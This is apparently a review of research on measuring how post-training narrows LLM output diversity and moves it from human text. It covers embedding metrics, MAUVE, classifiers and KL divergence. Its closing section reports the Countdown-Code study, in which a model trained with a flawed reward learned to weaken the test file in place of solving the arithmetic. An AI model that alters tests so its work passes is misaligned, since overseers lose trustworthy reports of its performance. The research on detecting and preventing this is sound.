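RL accounted for only 5 of the 66 percentage points of diversity that the Instruct model lost. In the Think models, RL recovered a little of the lost diversity. The average embedding distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. The average Vendi Score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, which means that 16 outputs were less varied than two completely different ones.

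RL can reduce diversity much more on a single task than it does on average. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Instruct model's embedding distance fell 45% during RL, from 0.141 to 0.078. DPO had raised the distance on that task, so the average pattern was reversed. Even on average, the Instruct model entered RL with only 39% of the base model's diversity, so a loss of 5 percentage points was about an eighth of what remained.

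The 93% for RL-Zero also calls for caution, because most of those RL runs barely changed the model's performance, and a run that barely changes what a model does will usually preserve its variety. The base model solved 56% of the GSM8K problems, and the six RL-Zero models solved between 50% and 61%. A judge comparing their stories with the base model's picked theirs about half the time. The type of reward made some difference, since the model rewarded for following formatting instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity and one rewarded for working code kept 88%.

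The researchers attribute the large loss in Think's SFT stage to its data, because two language models wrote all the example responses, while the Instruct examples came from a wider range of sources. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Instruct's SFT started from the Think SFT checkpoint, so its −38% combines the loss from Think's data with a partial recovery during training on Instruct's data. The study also has only one training run per stage and one family of models.

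Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, also found that the range of outputs narrowed after SFT across several model families. They suggest that this happens because the model neglects rare patterns in the small training set and forgets some of what it learned in pretraining.

Kirk and colleagues found a large loss of diversity after the SFT stage, when they used RL to train on human preferences. Olmo 3 learned from preferences during DPO, and its later RL stage used verifiable rewards. Kirk and colleagues' result is therefore more comparable to Instruct's 23% loss in DPO than to the results from Olmo 3's RL stage, so the two sets of findings don't necessarily conflict. Whether a stage trains on preferences may matter more than whether its algorithm counts as RL.

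Sampling the base model below its recommended temperature had little effect on these results. At its recommended settings, the base model's embedding distance averaged 0.37 instead of 0.32, so the loss of diversity in later stages would have looked slightly larger.

### When wording and meaning move in opposite directions

On story prompts, the Think model's EAD more than tripled between the base model and the final checkpoint, from 0.23 to 0.80, while its embedding distance fell by almost two-thirds, from 0.54 to 0.20. A researcher using only one of these measures would report either a large rise or a large fall in variety, depending on which one they used.

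The researchers attribute this to the trained models expressing much the same content in varied words. For example, "The keeper climbed the tower and found no one" and "Nobody was waiting when the old man reached the lamp" share almost no n-grams but describe the same event.

Repetition within the base model's stories may also be part of the explanation. EAD pools the n-grams of all 16 outputs, so it falls if a story repeats itself, even when the stories are very different from each other. Base models often get stuck repeating a phrase at low temperatures, and the base model's EAD on these prompts rose to 0.36 at its recommended settings. Calculating EAD separately for each story would show how much of the low score came from repetition within stories. If the base model's individual stories scored as low as the whole set, most of the increase in EAD would reflect less repetitive stories rather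 than a wider range of stories.

The other two measures showed the same split. The Vendi Score, which uses the same embeddings, fell from 6.9 to 2.6, while NLI diversity fell only from 1.16 to 1.12. The researchers take this to mean that the trained models still write logically distinct stories, but matching sentences by position could produce a score near 1 whether or not they do.

### Did the model lose variety or errors?

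A model that answers a sum correctly every time is less varied than one that gives several wrong answers, so some of the lost diversity could be an improvement. To estimate how much, the Olmo 3 researchers calculated embedding distance on six tasks with checkable answers, once for all outputs and once for correct outputs only.

On GSM8K, the distance between all outputs fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the final Think model, a drop of 0.121. Between correct outputs only, it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, a drop of 0.085. About 70% of the drop (0.085/0.121) therefore comes from the model writing correct solutions more alike, not from it making fewer errors.

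In their summary, the researchers report a remaining share of 83% for following format instructions, 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for MBPP (a set of basic Python problems), and under 10% for HumanEval (another coding test). These percentages are rough. For the final Think model on MBPP, the calculation above gives 65% rather than 38%, so the result may depend heavily on the choice of checkpoints. The study also reports two different rates at which the base model solved HumanEval problems, 1.6% in one table and 18% in another.

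Comparing the diversity of correct outputs can also mislead, because a prompt counts only if the model solved it at least twice. The base model's average therefore covers easier problems than the trained model's. If easy problems have fewer possible solutions, the comparison understates the base model's diversity and hides some of the diversity lost in training. The remedy is to use only prompts that both models solved at least twice, and to draw the same number of correct outputs from each model.

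The researchers made the Think models answer without reasoning first and concluded that this did not restore diversity. Their figures support that conclusion for most tasks, but not for summaries. On summaries of Reddit posts, embedding distance rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also became worse, with their win rate against reference summaries falling from 38% to 13%. Summaries have no single correct answer, so a study of them needs some other way to separate useful variety from bad writing.

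Shypula and colleagues designed a measure called effective semantic diversity. They gave models 108 open-ended programming prompts that described a program's input but not what it should do. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input. Two programs counted as the same if they gave identical results for every test input. The score is the number of different valid programs divided by the number of outputs.

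Suppose a base model writes ten programs, of which three run, and all three do different things. Its effective diversity is 0.3. A preference-tuned model also writes ten, of which nine run, but those nine do only five different things. Its effective diversity is 0.5, even though its working programs repeat one another more. Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models. Models tuned with DPO or RL produced less variety among valid programs than SFT and base models, but their effective diversity was higher because many more of their programs were valid.

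Comparing three out of three with five out of nine is unfair in one respect, because larger sets contain more repeats. If a model has two equally common ideas, two programs will contain 1.5 different ideas on average (75% of the number of programs), while ten will almost always contain two (20%). Shypula and colleagues therefore also use the share of pairs that differ, but their formula counts a pair with one working and one broken program as different. A model that wrote five identical working programs and five broken ones would score 25/45, or 0.56, while one that wrote ten identical working programs would score 0. Using only pairs of working programs avoids rewarding errors.

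For pairs of stories, Shypula and colleagues multiply together a language model's quality ratings of the two stories and a measure of how different the stories are. Preference-tuned models again scored higher. But this score can rise while stories become more alike. If each story's quality rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and the difference between the stories falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the score increases from 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096 to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128.

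Effective diversity counts only good outputs, so it suits a user who wants as many different usable outputs as possible. It does not show whether a model's outputs are as varied as human texts, which include bad stories and broken programs. A model that simulates a pupil, for example, is supposed to reproduce the kinds of errors pupils make, and this measure would exclude them. A study of human-likeness should calculate diversity for all outputs and for the good ones alone, and do the same for the human texts.

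### More diversity is not always more human

Most of these studies use a base or SFT model as the benchmark, so they show that variety fell but not whether it fell below the human level. For the Olmo 3 prompts, the embedding distance between stories was 0.54 for the base model and 0.20 at the end of training. If stories written by people scored 0.5, the final score would be far too low, but if they scored 0.25, the base model would have been further from the human level. The *New Yorker* experiment did have a human benchmark, and it found that style varied more than the human level for the Base model and less for the RLVR model.

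In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (October 2026), Creanga and Dinu found more varied verbs in machine texts than in human texts. They measured verb diversity, the number of different verbs in a text divided by its total number of verbs. Unlike the measures above, this describes variety within one text. Human texts averaged 0.572, and texts from Bloomz, an older language model, averaged 0.762. They then had Mistral-7B-Instruct rewrite machine texts three times, with instructions to make them sound more human and more varied in sentence structure. The rewrites averaged 0.924, further from the human average than the originals.

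Length could explain much of this difference. The human texts contained 61.6 verbs on average, the Bloomz texts 50.2 and the rewrites 18.1. A writer who always picked at random from the same 50 verbs would use about 36 different verbs in a text with 62 verbs, a ratio of 0.58, and about 15 in a text with 18 verbs, a ratio of 0.85. This increase, due to length alone, is more than three-quarters of the gap between the human texts and the rewrites. The same calculation gives 0.64 for a text with 50 verbs, so length accounts for less of the difference between the human and Bloomz texts.

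Creanga and Dinu also asked Mistral for 300 explanations in three styles. Those meant for a five-year-old had a verb diversity of 0.764, those in a neutral style 0.818 and those in the style of someone with a PhD 0.948. The texts for a child had the lowest verb diversity even though they were the shortest, at 112 tokens compared with 197 and 184, so length cannot explain the differences between styles. The human texts came from sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and scientific abstracts and did not answer the same prompts, so the comparison with 0.572 reflects differences in task as well as differences between people and models.

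The study is small, covers only English and doesn't test any model before and after RL. It is better evidence about how to interpret a diversity score than about the effects of RL. People repeat themselves, so avoiding repetition can make a model's outputs less human-like. The target for any diversity measure is therefore its value for human texts of the same kind and length, allowing for the noise floor.

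Entropy measures how evenly outputs are spread over categories, so a model can match the entropy of human writing without producing the same kinds of output. If people's stories are split evenly among five tones and a model's are split evenly among five others, the two sets have the same entropy but no tone in common.

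## Measuring distance from the distribution of human text

Researchers can check whether a model produces each kind of text about as often as people do by counting features chosen in advance, comparing embeddings, or training a classifier to tell human text from model text.

### Comparing the shares of categories

The simplest method sorts human and model texts into categories and compares the shares. Suppose people and a model write stories for the same prompts, with these tones:

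| Tone | People | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ominous | 10% | 55% | 45 points |
| Hopeful | 30% | 15% | 15 points |
| Comic | 30% | 15% | 15 points |
| Wistful | 30% | 15% | 15 points |

Entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, is 1.90 bits for the human stories and 1.71 for the model's, a fall of only 10%, although most of the model's stories are now ominous. Total variation distance is ½ × (0.45 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 0.45, so 45% of the model's stories would need a different tone to match the human shares.

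Now suppose the model writes 30% ominous stories, 10% hopeful, 30% comic and 30% wistful. These are the human shares in a different order, so the entropy is still 1.90 bits, but the total variation distance is 0.20.

Total variation distance depends on how the stories are grouped into categories. For the first model, combining the ominous and hopeful categories gives shares of 40/30/30 for people and 70/15/15 for the model, which lowers the distance from 0.45 to 0.30. Merging categories can never raise the distance, so the distance between the full distributions is at least as large as the distance measured with any set of categories.

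Labelling errors also shrink the distance if they affect human and model texts in the same way. If a classifier mislabels the model's stories more often than people's, the distance can grow or shrink. Checking the labels by hand on both sets of texts is therefore worthwhile.

### Grammar and word choice

Grammatical features are easier than tone to label automatically. In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), Reinhart, Brown and colleagues gave language models the first part of human-written texts and compared the models' continuations with the human ones. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises the results for six models and 66 features. Instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses, such as "leaving the door open", two to five times as often as people did. They used nominalizations (nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") 1.5 to 2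 times as often. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini used "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people did.

The journal version, *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025), reports that the differences were larger for instruction-tuned models than for base models and persisted in larger models. Some of the difference from human grammar therefore seems to arise after pretraining, although the comparison doesn't separate the effect of RL from that of other post-training stages.

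*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays written with language models had 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays people wrote themselves. Even when the models made only minimal edits to existing essays, pronouns fell by 31% to 56%. When people revised essays, the share of each part of speech typically changed by less than 5%. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues, 2025) also found systematic differences between the grammatical constructions in *New York Times* articles and those in imitations by six models.

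To allow for variation among human texts, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) scales the gap between model and human text by the typical difference between two consecutive chunks of human text. It also warns that a model whose texts are much more uniform than people's has failed to simulate human language. As with edit sizes, the model's average can match the human average even when its texts vary too little.

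The formula for combining many features also affects the result. *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning* measures the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the token frequencies of human and model text. For one SFT model, ten tokens, mostly common words such as "the" and "is", accounted for 87% of the squared distance. A word like "palpable" would contribute almost nothing, even if the model used it 100 times as often as humans do, because it would still be rare. Frequency ratios have the opposite weakness, since they can be enormous for words that hardly anyone would notice.

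### Combinations that single features miss

A model can match people on every feature separately and still combine the features in ways that people don't. Suppose half of people's stories are ominous and end in a death, and the other half are cheerful and end in a reunion. If half of a model's stories are ominous and end in a reunion, and the other half are cheerful and end in a death, the total variation distance is 0 for tone and 0 for endings, but 1 for the two together, because the model never writes a combination that people write.

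Kang and colleagues found a milder case in simulated customers for services such as hotel booking. They labelled what each turn in a conversation does, such as giving information or making a request, and compared the frequencies with those in human conversations. They used Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for disjoint ones. For single turns, the Qwen3-14B base model and its reasoning version were almost equally far from the human conversations, at 0.180 and 0.184. For pairs of consecutive turns, the reasoning version was further away, at 0.354 compared with 0.282. The reasoning version used each kind of turn about as often as the base model did, but in less human-like sequences.

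Other models in the study showed little or none of this effect. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B was about as close to people as its base model on pairs, and closer on single turns. An automatic labeller annotated the models' turns, while the human turns had existing annotations, so even a perfect imitation could have scored above 0. This makes comparisons between models more reliable than the absolute distances.

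Ten features with four categories each have about a million combinations (4¹⁰), so most would be empty in any realistic sample and the noise floor would be very high. Testing a few pairs of features that matter to the task is feasible. Embeddings and classifiers can cover more combinations, but it is harder to tell what they respond to.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets of embeddings without sorting them into categories. It uses a kernel, *k*, that turns the distance between two embeddings into a similarity between 0 and 1. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

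*k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖² / 2σ²)

Here ‖*x* − *y*‖ is the distance between the embeddings, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls as the distance grows. If *x* and *x*′ are human texts and *y* and *y*′ are model texts, then:

MMD² = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*)

If the two distributions are the same, a human text is on average as similar to a model text as to another human text, so the terms cancel. With the Gaussian kernel, the true value is 0 only if the distributions of embeddings are identical.

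The table of tones gives a simple example. Suppose two stories have a similarity of 1 if they share a tone and 0 otherwise.

- Two human stories share a tone with probability 0.1² + 3 × 0.3² = 0.28.
- Two of the model's stories do so with probability 0.55² + 3 × 0.15² = 0.37.
- One human and one model story do so with probability 0.1 × 0.55 + 3 × 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.19.

MMD² is therefore 0.28 + 0.37 − 2 × 0.19 = 0.27.

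The choice of σ can change the result. If σ is very large, all texts count as nearly identical and MMD is close to 0, while if it is very small, almost no two texts count as similar. In both cases, the score is a poor measure of how much the distributions differ. MMD scores from different studies can be compared only if the studies used the same embedding model, kernel and σ.

MMD also detects only differences that the embedding model represents, so the *New Yorker* study needed one embedding model for topic and another for style. Kang and colleagues warn that embeddings designed to capture meaning tend to ignore the speaker's emotional and cultural state, which matters a lot when a model is simulating a person.

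Rosmine's experiments show that an embedding distance can miss obvious flaws. Distribution Fine Tuning reduced the MMD of a 14-billion-parameter model to 0.018, compared with 0.037 for the best SFT version. But 8.1% of the outputs from a model trained with this method contained non-English characters, compared with only 0.1% of the human texts. A reader would immediately notice a stray Chinese character in an English article, but it may hardly change the article's embedding.

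The SFT model's token frequencies were closest to those of human text at a temperature of 1.0, but 36% of its outputs at that temperature contained non-English characters. Its MMD was best at a lower temperature, but at 0.7, 53% of its outputs had three sentences in a row starting with the same word, compared with 17% of human texts. No temperature did well on every measure, so choosing one by a single score would have hidden one of these faults.

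### MAUVE

*MAUVE* (2021) introduced another score based on embeddings. It distinguishes between two ways of failing: missing things that people write, and writing things that people don't. The calculation has six steps:

1. Convert every human and model text into an embedding.
2. Pool the embeddings and group them into *K* clusters with *k*-means, an algorithm that puts nearby points together.
3. Calculate the share of human texts in each cluster, *P*, and the share of model texts, *Q*.
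4. Form a mixture *R* = λ*P* + (1 − λ)*Q*, where λ is a number between 0 and 1.
5. Calculate KL(*Q*‖*R*), which is large if the model often writes things that people rarely write, and KL(*P*‖*R*), which is large if people write things that the model rarely writes. Turn each into a number between 0 and 1 with exp(−*c* × KL), where *c* is a positive constant, and plot the two numbers as a point.
6. Repeat for many values of λ, join the points into a curve, extend its ends to the axes and measure the area underneath.

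The area is 1 when the shares are identical. It is lowest when they have no cluster in common, and this minimum depends on *c*. It is 0.5 if *c* is 1 and about 0.004 if *c* is 5.

The constant also changes the scores in between. Suppose the clusters are the four tones, with *P* at 10/30/30/30 and *Q* at 55/15/15/15. When λ is 0.5, KL(*P*‖*R*) is 0.141 and KL(*Q*‖*R*) is 0.107, using natural logarithms. With *c* = 1, the area under the whole curve is about 0.965, which looks like a near-perfect match. With *c* = 5, the same shares give 0.58.

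Kang and colleagues calculated MAUVE for models that continued conversations in place of a human user, with 8 outputs per context and 1,024 contexts from each of three collections. Base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97, and instruction-tuned models scored substantially lower, by amounts that varied between models. A score near 1 can mean that the clusters are too coarse or *c* too small to reveal a difference, so Kang and colleagues go too far when they interpret it as showing that the two sets of text are statistically indistinguishable.

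Rosmine found this problem. Models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters all scored 0.996 or 0.997 on MAUVE, with or without Distribution Fine Tuning, while their MMD ranged from 0.018 to 0.047. A larger *c* would spread the scores out, but Rosmine points out that it would also make them vary more from run to run, and they were already too noisy to rank the models.

Rosmine's post also reports Fréchet distance, which summarises each set of embeddings by its mean and covariance. It falls from 201 to 164 for the 14-billion-parameter model, in line with MMD. However, the distance can be 0 for two different distributions if they share a mean and covariance. It would be a complete comparison only if the embeddings were Gaussian, and text embeddings generally aren't.

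Sample size and text length affect all of these scores. Finer clusters need larger samples, as with categories of tone. An embedding has the same number of coordinates whether it represents 50 words or 1,000, so the embedding of a longer text can lose details of phrasing. Repeating the comparison with every text cut to the same length is therefore useful.

Researchers can also test a score before relying on it. They can take two groups of human texts, replace 10% of one group with model outputs, and check whether the score moves clearly beyond the values it usually takes when both groups are entirely human. If it doesn't, a good score for a trained model would be weak evidence that the model's outputs are human-like.

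### Training a classifier to tell the difference

A classifier can find differences between human and model texts that researchers did not think to measure. The researcher trains it on texts from both sources, then measures its accuracy on new texts, half from each source. Texts that answer the same prompt should all go in the training set or all go in the test set, or the classifier may learn to recognise prompts.

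The best possible classifier assigns each text to whichever source is more likely to produce it. Its accuracy is:

best accuracy = ½ + ½ × total variation distance

Suppose the classifier's only input is a story's tone. Given the table of tones, the best rule is to label ominous stories as the model's and all others as human. This rule is right for 55% of the model's stories and 90% of people's, so its accuracy is 72.5%, which equals ½ + ½ × 0.45.

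By the same formula, a classifier's accuracy also gives a minimum for the distance. If a classifier is right 80% of the time, the distance must be at least 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. It could be larger, because a better classifier might be more accurate. Because of sampling error, the 95% interval for an accuracy of 80% on 400 test texts runs from about 76% to 84%, so a cautious minimum is 2 × 0.76 − 1 = 0.52.

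The result depends on the classifier's skill, so low accuracy is hard to interpret. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) separates two reasons why a judge may fail to identify a machine: the human and machine responses may overlap almost completely, or they may differ in ways the judge doesn't detect. The study used more than 3,800 people and GPT models as judges. People found GPT-5's responses harder to identify than GPT-4's, but GPT-5 was a more accurate judge than GPT-4. Another judge may still succeed when one does no better than guessing.

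Judges sometimes detect a difference between the model and the human but mistake one for the other. Kang and colleagues discuss a test in which judges took a GPT model for the human 70% of the time, which others had described as passing the Turing test. As with win rates, a figure so far from 50% points to a real difference, since reversing every verdict would make the judges right 70% of the time.

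High classifier accuracy doesn't show that the difference between model outputs and human text matters. If every model output ended with a blank line and no human text did, a classifier could be right every time. The total variation distance would be 1, even though the difference would be unimportant. Researchers should find out what the classifier relies on, remove trivial clues and train it again.

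### A computational Turing test

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish people's social media replies from those of nine open models. The models replied to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit while imitating particular users. For each comparison, the researchers used equal numbers of human and model replies and averaged the results of three training runs.

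When the prompt included a description of the user, accuracy was at least 85% for every model on every platform, so the distance was at least 0.7. Showing the model ten of the user's earlier replies lowered accuracy by about 2 to 6 points, and adding related posts by the same user lowered it by another 2 to 10. With the best prompts, accuracy for most of the base models was between 75% and 85%. Fine-tuning on people's replies had mixed effects and made some base models easier to detect.

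Base models were generally harder to detect than instruction-tuned ones. However, only Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B appeared in both forms, and the two Mistral models came from different releases, so there were few matched models to compare.

The classifiers may also have relied on differences created by the test's design. The human texts were a random sample of messages, not replies to the posts the models answered, and the prompts asked the models for a single sentence. In a separate classifier that used named features, word count was one of the most useful features for Bluesky and Reddit. Comparing human and model replies of the same length to the same posts would show how much of the accuracy came from style.

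Pagan and colleagues also counted words in 194 categories, covering topics and emotions, and corrected for the number of tests. Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus were among the harder models to detect, but they differed from people in more of these categories than most of the other models did. Both results can be true because a classifier labels one short reply at a time, while a category test pools thousands of replies and can detect a difference too small to identify any one of them.

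Basani and Chen (2025), in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, review theoretical work showing that detection becomes harder as a model approaches human text but may remain possible with enough samples. For example, a classifier with 55% accuracy is almost useless for deciding whether a person or a model wrote a particular essay, but 55% accuracy on 2,000 essays is more than four standard errors above chance, which is strong evidence that the distributions of human and model text differ.

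### Human, base and post-trained continuations

In their study of AI-like style, Anand and colleagues ran AI-text detectors on the continuations from humans, base models and post-trained models, and also measured how much these continuations overlapped with human text. They used 100 openings in each of the five domains and sampled every model at a temperature of 1.0.

To measure overlap, the researchers searched a corpus of about 600 billion tokens for exact matches. The table gives the average length of the longest matching run starting at each word, and the share of words inside matching runs of at least ten words. Each cell lists the values for people, base models and post-trained models, in that order.

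| Domain | Average matching run, in words | Words in runs of ten or more |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.2 / 8.8 / 6.3 | 64.7% / 37.5% / 23.7% |
| Fiction | 10.3 / 6.8 / 5.2 | 67.6% / 26.4% / 11.8% |
| Opinion pieces | 6.1 / 5.1 / 4.8 | 18.5% / 8.0% / 4.5% |
| College essays | 10.7 / 5.7 / 4.9 | 51.7% / 12.6% / 8.0% |
| News | 11.7 / 7.8 / 5.3 | 55.0% / 25.0% / 12.0% |

The order is the same in every row, but the size of the gaps depends on the corpus. The corpus closely covers the sources of the abstracts, fiction, essays and news, but covers the opinion pieces less directly. For the opinion pieces, the average run is only 6% shorter for post-trained models than for base models, compared with 31% for news.

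Overlap can also rise without the writing becoming more human-like. A base model might reproduce a passage it memorised in pretraining, and a model that copied whole sentences, like OpenAI's early summariser, would score very well if its sources were in the corpus. Stock phrases also raise overlap, because they lengthen the matching runs even when a model uses them far too often. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found "one of the most" 2,787 times in its larger collection of model text and 870 times in the human one.

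### What the detectors flagged

Anand and colleagues then ran seven AI-text detectors on the continuations. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' texts and 9.2% of the base models' texts. GPTZero, also commercial, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively. Only Fast-DetectGPT did not flag post-trained texts more often than base texts, and it also had a higher false-positive rate on human writing.

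The total variation distance between two sets of texts is at least the difference between their flagging rates, because the detector divides all texts into two categories. With Pangram's rates, the distance between the base and post-trained texts is at least 0.985 − 0.092 = 0.89. Post-training therefore left little overlap between the two sets in these samples.

The low rate for base models doesn't show that their texts are close to human writing. Basani and Chen note that trained detectors often do badly on models and subjects missing from their training data. A detector trained mostly on chatbot outputs may therefore fail to detect a base model's text. In the social media study, classifiers trained on each model's own outputs identified base models' replies most of the time. The tasks were different, but the contrast suggests that a general-purpose detector can't establish how human-like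 a base model's writing is.

Anand and colleagues also filtered out broken base-model outputs and used a language model to help choose sound ones, so that the detectors wouldn't flag a text merely for being incoherent. This makes the comparison of style cleaner, but the 9.2% figure covers only the selected texts, not everything a base model would write.

**False positives.** A flagging rate means little without the rate for human texts from the same source. If a detector flags 12% of a model's texts and 10% of people's, it has found almost no difference. Originality.ai, a third commercial detector, caught many of the models' texts but also flagged more human writing. Pangram distinguished post-trained from human texts most accurately, with 98.2% accuracy overall but only 60% on scientific abstracts. The averages suggest that the 60% comes from just one of the eight models, so it isn't a firm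 estimate, but it is a reason to check formal writing separately.

Some detectors also rely on how predictable a text is. Basani and Chen used GPT-2 to measure how surprising each word was in 200 human essays and 200 by GPT-4-Turbo. The human essays varied more, both in average surprise and in how much surprise fluctuated within an essay. A detector based on this pattern may mistake plain or formulaic human writing for a model's, so the human reference texts should include such writing if the model's users produce it.

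The base models received the opening of a text, while the post-trained models received a chat instruction that described the topic and gave the first words. To check whether this difference explained the result, Anand and colleagues gave the base and post-trained versions of three models the same plain-text prompt. The post-trained versions were still flagged more often, by 90 points for Gemma-2-9B, 51 for Llama-3.1-8B and 31 for Qwen2.5-7B, so post-training had a large effect of its own.

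**Different training stages.** Most of these comparisons cover an entire post-training pipeline, and Anand and colleagues say that their results can't identify which component caused the change. Running the same detector on the checkpoints just before and after RL would narrow down the cause, but if the detector already flagged 98% of the texts before RL, it could hardly register a further move away from human writing.

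A new classifier trained to distinguish the outputs of those two checkpoints avoids that ceiling and gives a lower bound on how far RL moved the text. It doesn't show whether the text moved towards or away from human writing, so each checkpoint's outputs also need a separate comparison with the human texts, using the same kind of classifier and the same amount of training data.

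## Measuring drift with probabilities: KL divergence and the likelihood of human responses

A language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Researchers with access to these probabilities can measure how far RL moved a model from its starting point, and how much probability the model gives to responses people wrote. The two measures can give conflicting results, because the starting model may not write like people.

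### KL divergence from the starting model

Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the trained model gives to an output *y*, and *q*(*y*) the probability that the starting model gives to it. The KL divergence from the trained model to the starting model is:

KL(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*(*y*) × ln(*p*(*y*) / *q*(*y*))

The sum covers every possible output to a prompt. The result is 0 if the two models give the same probabilities, and it has no upper limit. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

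Suppose the starting model fixes a bug with a rewrite 10% of the time and a small edit 90% of the time, and RL changes this to 50% each. The KL divergence of the RL model from the starting model is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), or 0.51 nats. Swapping the two models gives 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.37 nats, so a study has to state which direction it used. As with total variation distance, finer categories could raise these values but not lower them.

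Nobody can list every possible output, so researchers estimate the divergence from samples. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, part of his course on post-training, gives the usual procedure:

1. Sample outputs from the trained model.
2. Run each output through both models and record the log-probability of every token in it.
3. Subtract the starting model's log-probabilities from the trained model's and add up the differences.
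4. Average the totals over many outputs and prompts.

In the bug-fixing example, each rewrite contributes ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 and each small edit contributes ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.59. The average is again 0.51. A single output can have a negative value even though the true divergence is never negative, so an estimate from a few outputs is unreliable.

The sampling and the probability calculation must also use the same settings. If a researcher samples at a temperature of 0.6 but calculates the probabilities at 1.0, the samples don't come from the distribution in the formula, so the average is no longer an estimate of the divergence.

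### The KL penalty

Many RL methods subtract β × KL from the reward, where β is the penalty weight. In its 2019 experiments with human preferences, OpenAI set a target KL divergence and had the training program adjust β by up to 2% at a time to keep the divergence near that target. According to Lambert, runs with different random seeds therefore ended at about the same divergence, which made them easier to compare.

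Developers now tend to give the KL penalty a small fixed weight or leave it out. Lambert reports that GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up improvement, and that the recipes for Kimi K2 to K3 don't use one. He also worked on TMax, a recipe for training agents. A small penalty made its training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version left it out. Researchers can still measure the divergence when they train without a penalty. In one such run that Lambert shows, from an OLMo 2 model, the divergence rose and then fluctuated while the reward climbed. He considers this healthy, whereas a very large divergence usually means a bug or a broken model.

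The divergence also helps predict which models will lose earlier skills. *RL's Razor* (2026), as summarised by Lambert, found that RL tends to settle on solutions close to the starting model even without a penalty. The divergence on the new task, measured in the opposite direction, explained 96% of the variation in how much models forgot.

Neither use involves any human text. The starting model is a good substitute for human text only to the extent that it writes like people, and where it doesn't, moving away from it may be an improvement. Suppose RL changed the model in the earlier table of tones, which wrote 55% ominous stories, to match the human shares exactly. The KL divergence from the starting model would be 0.1 × ln(0.10/0.55) + 0.9 × ln(0.30/0.15), or 0.45 nats. A KL penalty would discourage this change even though it removes the whole gap in tone.

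### Why a small value can hide a large change

Suppose the starting model does something with probability *p*, and the trained model always does it. If nothing else changes, the KL divergence is ln(1/*p*). If the trained model never does it, the divergence is ln(1/(1 − *p*)).

| Starting probability | KL if the model always does it | Deduction from the reward at β = 0.01 | KL if the model never does it |
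|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.007 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 0.023 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 0.046 | 0.01 |
| One in a million | 13.82 | 0.138 | 0.000001 |

A model that goes from showing a habit in 10% of its outputs to showing it in all of them therefore has a KL divergence of only 2.3 nats. At a weight of 0.01, the penalty subtracts 0.023 from a reward of 1. If the habit raises the chance of earning that reward by even 3 percentage points, adopting it still increases the expected reward after the penalty.

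The last column matters for diversity. A model that stops writing a kind of story it used to write 10% of the time adds only 0.11 nats, because the average covers only the trained model's outputs, which no longer include those stories. Measuring in the opposite direction, from the starting model to the trained one, would reveal the loss, because that value becomes very large when the trained model gives almost no probability to something the starting model often wrote.

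### The Countdown-Code experiment

Damani and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty could stop a model from cheating. In the game Countdown, a player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target, such as using 2, 29 and 54 to make 56 (54/2 + 29). Countdown-Code turns this into a programming task. The model receives a file for its solution and a file with the test that checks it, and must return both without changing the test.

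The researchers computed the training reward by running the model's solution against the test file that the model returned. A model could earn the reward by weakening the test instead of solving the problem. To detect this, the researchers also ran each solution against the original test. They defined the hacking rate as the average training reward minus the average score on the original test. If 97% of outputs earn the reward but 1% pass the original test, the hacking rate is 96%.

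They used 15,000 problems for training and 800 for testing. They first trained Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct with SFT on demonstrations from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and 10% of these demonstrations cheated. All the other runs started from this SFT checkpoint:

- RLVR with the flawed training reward.
- RLVR with the original test as the reward, to show what training could achieve without the flaw.
- VARL, their method that multiplies the reward by a discriminator's estimate that an output is a demonstration.
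- RL with the discriminator's estimate alone.

RLVR with the flawed reward trained the model to edit the test instead of doing the arithmetic. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as RLVR with the original test, and the model's reasoning grew longer as it tried more combinations. SFT and the discriminator-only run produced little cheating but barely improved accuracy. Cheating appeared briefly under VARL, around step 30, then fell to almost nothing. The researchers suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to recognise it as the model's work and the reward for it fell.

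They then repeated SFT followed by RLVR with KL weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. The hacking rate stayed above 96% at every weight, compared with 1% for VARL. They say the VARL run used a weight of 0.001, but their appendix lists no KL penalty for Countdown-Code. The discrepancy probably matters little, since even a weight of 0.01 did not stop the hacking under RLVR.

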